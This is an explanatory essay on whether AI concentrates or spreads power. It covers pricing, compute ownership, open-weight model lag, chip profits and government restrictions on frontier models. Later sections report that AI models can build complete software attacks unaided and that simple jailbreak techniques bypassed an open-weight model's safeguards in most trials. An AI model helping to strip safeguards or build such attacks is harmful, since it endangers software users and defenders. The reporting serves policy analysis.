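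This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can use AI to get more from a company. But the gain could shrink. If banks have been taking good writing as a sign of a serious customer, they will stop once every complaint is well written, as employers on Freelancer.com did with proposals. Banks can also use AI to answer complaints, and they can afford more of it than their customers can.

### Buying more attempts

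The most direct way to buy ability is to pay for AI agents to attempt a problem many times and test the results.

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, such as finding the flaw in a contract, and anyone can recognise the solution once they see it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance with a model that succeeds 10% of the time | Chance with a model that succeeds 30% of the time |
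|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

Ten attempts with the weaker model beat one attempt with the stronger. But paying for more attempts stops helping if the model can never solve the problem, if it makes the same mistake each time, or if nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Someone who knows the field can therefore make better use of a large budget than a rich novice can.

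Providers' prices reflect this demand. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pro in December 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of its standard subscription. When Anthropic introduced its Max plans in April 2025, $100 a month bought five times as much use as its $20 plan, and $200 bought twenty times as much, so the heaviest users paid half as much per unit of use. Almost no one in poor countries can afford such plans. Imas cites a calculation that a ChatGPT Pro subscription, apparently for a year, would cost 38.6 months of income in a low-income country.

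People who pay tend to save the strongest model for valuable work. Among Claude's users, each extra $10 in the hourly wage for a task goes with a 1.5 percentage point increase in the share of conversations that use Opus. Among developers and businesses that connect their own software to Claude and pay by usage, the increase is 2.8 points.

Using AI on large projects costs far more than a subscription. In 2026, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That price is a bargain for a company and could let a small firm attempt what only a large one could before, but few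 individuals could afford it.

Skill can replace some of this spending. Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, had groups of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination between the agents gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. For now, the saving goes to people who know how to organise agents, but everyone would benefit if providers built such methods into their products.

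### Models that providers keep to themselves

Even the richest customer can't buy every model. Providers finish and use models before they release them, and some they never release.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that doubling a long list must roughly quadruple the work. With the new method, doubling the list multiplies the work by about 3.998. This saves almost no time in practice, but theorists had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

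The result shows that an unreleased model could do research at the highest level. It doesn't show whether any model on sale could have solved the same problem, or how far ahead the unreleased model was.

Such a lead can last even if each model soon goes on sale. If a provider releases every model six months after starting to use it internally, customers get every improvement, but the provider stays six months ahead. The delay hardly matters for most work, but it matters a great deal when only the first to succeed gets the reward, as with a patent or a trading strategy. It would also matter if the provider started to compete with its own customers.

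Providers have good reasons to delay releasing a model, since they need to test it for safety, and governments sometimes limit a release. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models on sale, so they don't remove the provider's lead. Users could therefore all have the same AI while the company that supplies it has a better one.

### Free versions and falling prices

The main reason to expect more equal access is that any given level of AI quickly becomes cheap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also offer free versions of their chatbots.

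Cheaper AI can help the poorer side even if the richer side buys more of it too. Take the model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, and suppose a tenant can afford one attempt and a landlord 50. The tenant has a 10 per cent chance of finding the solution and the landlord 99.5 per cent. If the price falls to a tenth, the tenant can afford ten attempts and the landlord 500. The landlord still buys 50 times as much, but the tenant's chance is now 65 per cent and the landlord's can barely rise. If the price falls to a tenth again, both will almost certainly find the solution.

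This works because the problem has a solution, and finding it again adds nothing. The same is true of understanding a medical bill or writing a clear complaint, and a free model may soon be all anyone needs for these tasks. Bargaining is different, because each side's result depends on the other's skill. A future free model may haggle as well as Opus 4.5 did, but its user could still overpay if the seller's agent is better.

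## Is the supply of models and compute concentrating?

AI can get better and cheaper every year and still come from only a few companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model who controls decisions inside a firm, while Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, ask how many firms will supply the AI. Korinek and Vipra found that AI companies were competing fiercely at the time, but identified several reasons the competition might not last.

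### Why few companies might survive

Training a leading model costs a great deal upfront, but answering each additional question costs very little by comparison. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year.

Training costs favour large providers. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a provider with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. A provider can also sell the same model to law firms, hospitals and software companies, which spreads the cost further.

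Newcomers also struggle to get what they need for training. By one estimate in early 2024, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for the main type of AI chip in data centres. Large technology companies can train on their own users' posts and videos, while 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI from collecting their articles. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new company must pay extra to attract them.

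The number of providers that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Suppose providers together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each provider must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. In the table, training costs triple each year while earnings double.

| Year | Earnings of all providers before training costs | Training cost for each provider | Providers that can cover their costs |
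|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $10 billion | 6 |
| 2 | $120 billion | $30 billion | 4 |
| 3 | $240 billion | $90 billion | 2 |

If earnings tripled too, there would still be room for six. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster.

### Tipping and owning several layers

A market tips when one company's lead helps it get further ahead, until its rivals give up. Social networks tip easily because people join the one their friends use. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is much weaker in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Providers can learn from their users' conversations, but this is not the main way models improve. Habit matters more, because many people stay with the chatbot they know.

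The AI industry also has its own source of concentration, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If the leader's better model lets it finish each new generation in nine months while a rival needs twelve, its lead grows by three months with each generation. The lead would grow more slowly, or not at all, if progress became harder near the frontier or if rivals could use equally good models in their own research.

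Vertical integration, in which one company owns several layers of the supply chain, could also reduce competition. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and builds them into Gmail. This can make AI cheaper, because separate companies would each add a profit margin. But a company that sells chips or computing time to its rivals can charge them more or refuse to supply them. Korinek and Vipra worried about Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models.

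### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Compute ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of that compute comes from chips Google designed. These estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China.

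The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
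|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The order is uncertain. Google DeepMind could have been using anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers combined probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to uses such as choosing which posts and adverts people see on social media.

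OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies with a fifth of the world's compute kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI compute will belong to just two companies").

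Such growth may be too expensive to sustain. Mantell and Stewart report projections that the largest cloud and internet companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as companies build more of it. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth from that point would require investment to more than double every year, which would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

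So far, owners of compute have not cut off their rivals. OpenAI is no longer limited to Microsoft and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents compute from its competitor Google and has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Having several suppliers makes OpenAI and Anthropic less dependent on any one of them.

Companies are still expanding into more layers of the AI industry. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), economic commentator Klein writes that the AI developers "are becoming hyperscalers", meaning giant operators of data centres. Nvidia, which started in chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

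### China has far less

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This gap matters for competition because Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 working chips, which together match 81,000 Nvidia H100s. About 32,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would do the same work.

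Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Horinger could plausibly have anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the highest figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. US export controls limit its access to the equipment it needs. Other countries can't count on Huawei as an alternative to Nvidia either, because the company has put off selling its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

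### Models change places

No single company has won the market for models. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Google had 7 per cent. Less than a year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best model beat the second best only about 55 per cent of the time. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

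By 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue therefore rose from roughly 30 to 63 per cent. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead, because it counts all the money from sales through partners and OpenAI does not. The comparison also leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese companies.

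Changes at the top don't prove that a market is open, because two companies can keep overtaking each other while nobody else can enter. xAI, for example, showed in 2024 that a newcomer with enough money could catch up quickly, but by 2026 it was renting out one of its main data centres to a competitor.

Prices are better evidence of competition. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-4 series by 92 per cent in less than 20 months while improving the models. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it later released with open weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares the model's price and scores with those of closed models, whose makers do not release their weights. Kimi cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

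On an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53. Customers could therefore get similar ability from four companies. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more, though, if it writes more tokens to finish the same task.

Computing time has become more expensive even as AI models have become cheaper to use. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the likely cause. Providers have partly offset this by getting more work out of each chip. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

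### Who makes the money

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The companies define these figures differently, but the different definitions can't explain a gap this large.

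In one quarter, Nvidia kept almost 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. If competition had forced it to accept 50 cents, its data-centre customers would have paid about $54 billion for the same products instead of $107.6 billion. The saving is about twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI that quarter.

This suggests that market power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers, is now mainly in chips. Anthropic mostly blamed its loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing, which is consistent with this. Part of Nvidia's profit may come from a temporary shortage, because demand for AI chips has grown faster than supply. But a shortage would not easily explain margins that stay high after supply catches up.

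Nvidia also depends on a few large customers. The biggest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, more than half the total, and several of them design their own chips. Google already gets most of its compute from its own chips, which gives it a much stronger bargaining position than a company that can buy only from Nvidia. For the next quarter, Nvidia expected to keep 71 to 72 cents of each dollar of sales, only slightly less than before.

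OpenAI and Anthropic could become stronger despite their losses, since both are spending heavily on models and data centres that they expect to pay off later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many internet companies also lost money for years while they competed for users, until most gave up and the few survivors earned very large profits. A provider can also have power over its users while losing money, because it can change its terms or cut them off.

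### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models could prevent that outcome by giving customers something to switch to. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis index and finds the first day on which a closed model on sale matched it.

On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

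The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its files on 4 November. The lag at release has followed no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Other measures show open models lagging further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so private tests are probably more reliable. None of these figures includes models that companies have not released.

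An open-weight model limits what closed providers can charge, even if it is somewhat worse. Suppose the best closed model is worth $100 a month to a small firm. An open-weight model is worth $90 but costs $30 in computing to run, so the firm would be $60 better off with it. The closed provider can then charge at most $40. If the open-weight model were worth only $60, the closed provider could charge up to $70.

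### Why a free model still needs compute

The firm in this example pays nothing for the open-weight model itself, but it still pays for computing. If that cost doubled to $60, the firm would be only $30 better off with the open-weight model, and the closed provider could again charge up to $70.

The best open-weight models are far too big for an ordinary computer. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and a computer must hold them in memory to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory and an H100 GPU has 80, so it would take 35 H100s just to hold the model.

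*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the model's files let other companies run it on their own chips. Customers can then choose between several hosts, and no host can withdraw the model from everyone. But those hosts mostly need the same scarce chips as everyone else, so users of open-weight models still depend on the owners of compute, even if they no longer depend on the model's maker.

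### Whether the alternative will last

A new American rule could slow the release of open-weight models. Chinese companies had been renting time in data centres abroad on Nvidia chips that they could not import. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

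The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Suppose each new Kimi model is two months behind the leader at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. The lag with yearly releases would probably be even longer, because a company with less compute would also find it harder to get within two months of the leader.

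The effect on customers would be smaller if other companies released good open-weight models in between. The government may also grant some licences, so Moonshot may keep some of its access. Amazon can still train models on its own chips in the United States, although Ergo is about three months further behind than Kimi.

Developers also need a reason to keep giving models away. Amazon rents out computing, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its machines. Meta released its early Llama models free partly because it earned its money from advertising. A company that depends on selling access to its models has less reason to give away one that people will pay for.

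Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open-weight models depends more on economics than on technical ability. It predicts that businesses will increasingly use them for repetitive tasks, while closed developers may get ahead in some areas by learning directly from their users. Open models would then most likely be a cheap alternative for routine work but a weaker one for the most demanding work, where a small difference in ability can be worth a lot.

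### Figures to watch

A market is contested if customers have good alternatives and new companies can still enter. The thresholds in this table are rough judgements.

| Figure | Latest value | If the market stays contested | If it is closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working AI compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% (end of 2025) | Less than a third | More than half |
| Lag of the best open-weight model | About 3 months (Raschka) | Less than 6 months | More than a year |
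| Companies with a model close to the best | 4 (October 2026) | 4 or more | 1 or 2 |
| Price of closed models compared with a similar open-weight one | The same to double | Similar | Several times higher |
| Operating profits of the leading model providers | Losses | Modest profits | Large profits while prices rise |

If compute were concentrated and open models lagged far behind closed ones, customers would have few alternatives and newcomers would lack the chips to create any. Concentrated compute alone would not close the market if customers could still choose between several good models, and a long lag would matter less if four closed providers were still competing on price.

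Nvidia's profit margin would help show whether the chip market is becoming more competitive. If it fell towards 50 per cent while customers switched to Google's and Amazon's chips, computing should become cheaper for model developers and for anyone running an open-weight model. But if it fell only because memory or manufacturing became more expensive, the profits would have moved to another supplier.

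The most direct evidence would come from a large price rise by a leading provider. If many customers left within a few months and the provider had to reverse the increase, the market would still be competitive. If customers complained but stayed, the provider would know it could raise prices again.

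## Does the spread of dangerous abilities tighten control over access?

A provider may refuse to serve someone who can afford its price. The models that help people write and program could also help some of them break into computers or make biological weapons. This gives governments and providers a reason to decide who may use the strongest AI. Making people more equal in ability could therefore concentrate control over access, even in a market with many competitors.

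The argument has three steps:

1. AI gives many more people the ability to do great harm.
2. Governments and providers respond by limiting who may use the strongest models.
3. The limits prevent enough harm to justify the power they give to whoever sets them.

Suppose one person in a million would carry out a certain attack if they knew how. If 10,000 people know how, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of them would do it. If AI teaches 100 million people, about 100 of them would. The danger depends on how many people have the ability, so it would grow as more people learned, even if AI helped experts more than novices. The example overstates the risk if people who badly want to attack would have learned how anyway.

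### Whether novices become more dangerous

In biology, the evidence differs between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. On computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

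*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did eight weeks of practical work in a laboratory. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole set of tasks than those with only the internet. They did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but this could be due to chance. Laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which may be harder to get from a chatbot than facts are. Both studies came out in February 2026, so they can't show what newer models add.

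A computer attack needs no laboratory, so AI can do more of it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that two models can build complete attacks on software without human help. They are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. If a model can do the whole job, the skill of the person using it matters much less. But these tests of the models don't measure how much harm a novice could do with one.

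Records of software flaws provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes an exponential rise in recorded flaws and expects the rise to take a long time to level off.

Such a rise can mean more attacks even if attackers exploit the same small share of flaws. If they exploit one in 100, they use 500 when 50,000 are on record and 1,000 when 100,000 are. But most newly recorded flaws were probably already in the software, and its makers can repair a flaw only after someone finds it. A count of flaws also doesn't show how much damage attackers did or whether they were novices.

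In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) wrote that as late as September he had seen no increase in attacks on flaws that software makers didn't yet know about. He suspected that criminals were doing well enough with old flaws that they didn't need to find new ones.

In early October, Lambert argued that little had happened in the month since Zhipu released GLM-5.3's files, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in the same way. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people named "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

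AI has probably made cyberattacks easier, and it clearly helps novices answer dangerous questions about biology. There is much less evidence that it enables novices to do the most dangerous things in practice.

### The events of June and July 2026

Restrictions on access began before anyone had established how dangerous novices were. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

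On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told government agencies to develop secret tests of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

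Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit the transfer of technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

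On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

These events moved power from providers to the government. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic depended on officials for permission to sell its best products, just as its customers depended on Anthropic for those products. Customers had no more say than before, and either Anthropic or the government could now cut off their access.

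Security concerns may not fully explain the withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been fighting over safeguards on military uses of Claude. But OpenAI had no similar quarrel with the government, so the request to OpenAI is some evidence that punishment was not the whole explanation.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

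Under an ordinary licensing system, a company can read the conditions it must meet and appeal if officials refuse. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has licensing without these protections. He says the system resulted from several steps together rather than any single one. The administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model, all without a law from Congress. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

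The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) comes from a different political position but also describes the order as a compulsory approval system in disguise. It notes that its author predicted this when Trump signed the order.

In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the government had still not published its framework for companies. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

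Conner worries most about abuse. Because the rules are secret, he writes, a president could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. Conner offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, because neither felt free to serve the public until officials agreed. It is less clear whether the practice has continued. Mantell and Stewart report that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. This staged release resembles that of GPT-5.6, but companies also have their own reasons to test a model with a few customers first.

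Providers have also begun to restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but said only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Most users lose very little from this. A small firm can still use Astra to write its contracts, but a small security firm may have to wait for abilities its larger competitors already have.

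### Withholding a discovery

Providers can also withhold discoveries made with their models. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data on the internet. The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

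The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules.

The degree of danger seems to explain the secrecy. In July, Anthropic had published detailed descriptions of two other cryptographic attacks (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026), neither of which affected any system in use.

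The December findings show how a dangerous ability can strengthen a provider's position, though they don't show that novices have become dangerous, because they came from specialists with unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI know something about the security of the internet that almost nobody else does. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies point out that people come to trust cryptography because it survives repeated attempts to break it. Unless the companies make exceptions, independent cryptographers who want to try will have weaker tools than the companies' own staff.

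### Models that nobody can recall

A government can order Anthropic to switch off a model because the model runs on computers Anthropic controls. It can't do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that the developer also can no longer monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards. Users can often remove the safeguards that remain.

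Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and benefits if customers distrust open models. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards posed little obstacle when it tested two other Chinese open-weight models.

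How long a restriction on closed models can work therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, Barry estimates this lag using Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

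AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model did about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. Less than five months after that withdrawal, anyone could download a model with similar ability to attack computers.

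Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one six months after the closed one is ready. If the provider restricts the closed model for up to six months, attackers get the ability later by the length of the restriction. Restricting it for a year doesn't delay them further, because they can use the open model after six months. For the last six months, the restriction affects only people who wanted the closed model for honest work.

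Longer restrictions could also drive customers to foreign suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow U.S. innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad.

A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control something other than American models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only at the right chokepoints. Compute is an obvious candidate, because large open-weight models need many chips, and the United States already limits Chinese companies' use of the best American chips. But if the companies that rent out chips had to check what each customer was running, control would shift to an already highly concentrated part of the industry.

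### The safety case for restricting access

Supporters of restricted access can accept that it only delays attackers, because the delay gives people time to repair software. If repairers fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 34 per cent after a four-month head start and 47 per cent after six months. Without a head start, every flaw would still be open when attackers gained access.

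Project Glasswing is the best example of this. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed, and it comes from the company that ran the programme.

Even a published security fix doesn't protect people until it reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. As open-weight models improve, defenders will need to deliver fixes faster as well as find flaws earlier.

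The case for restriction is stronger for biology if AI comes to help novices with practical work. A software company can repair its program after an attack, but no comparable fix can make people immune to a new disease. The laboratory trial suggests that models from mid-2025 did not yet help novices in this way.

### Two objections

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects the idea that safety requires a government or a few laboratories to control advanced AI. In *All Watched Over*, written in a personal capacity in July 2026, he accepts that the risks are real but argues that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in the United States during Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against communists, and the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed how much it was spying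 on ordinary people. Barak writes that in both cases people later concluded that the loss of liberty had not been worth it.

He wants people to invest in safeguards and to measure both the risks and how well the safeguards work. He also doubts that a society can concentrate control for now and spread it later, since revolutions that begin this way often end in dictatorship. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he counts the AI itself as a party.

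Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says the field is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a few companies let them. He thinks this makes AI less safe, because fewer people can look for mistakes and challenge accepted ideas if the best models are secret. He says medicine and aviation improved because many people could do both.

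Konwinski's main example is a provider's use of its own power. Anthropic adopted a policy that could make a product's answers worse, without notice, for users who appeared to be using it to train a competing model. It reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to make it.

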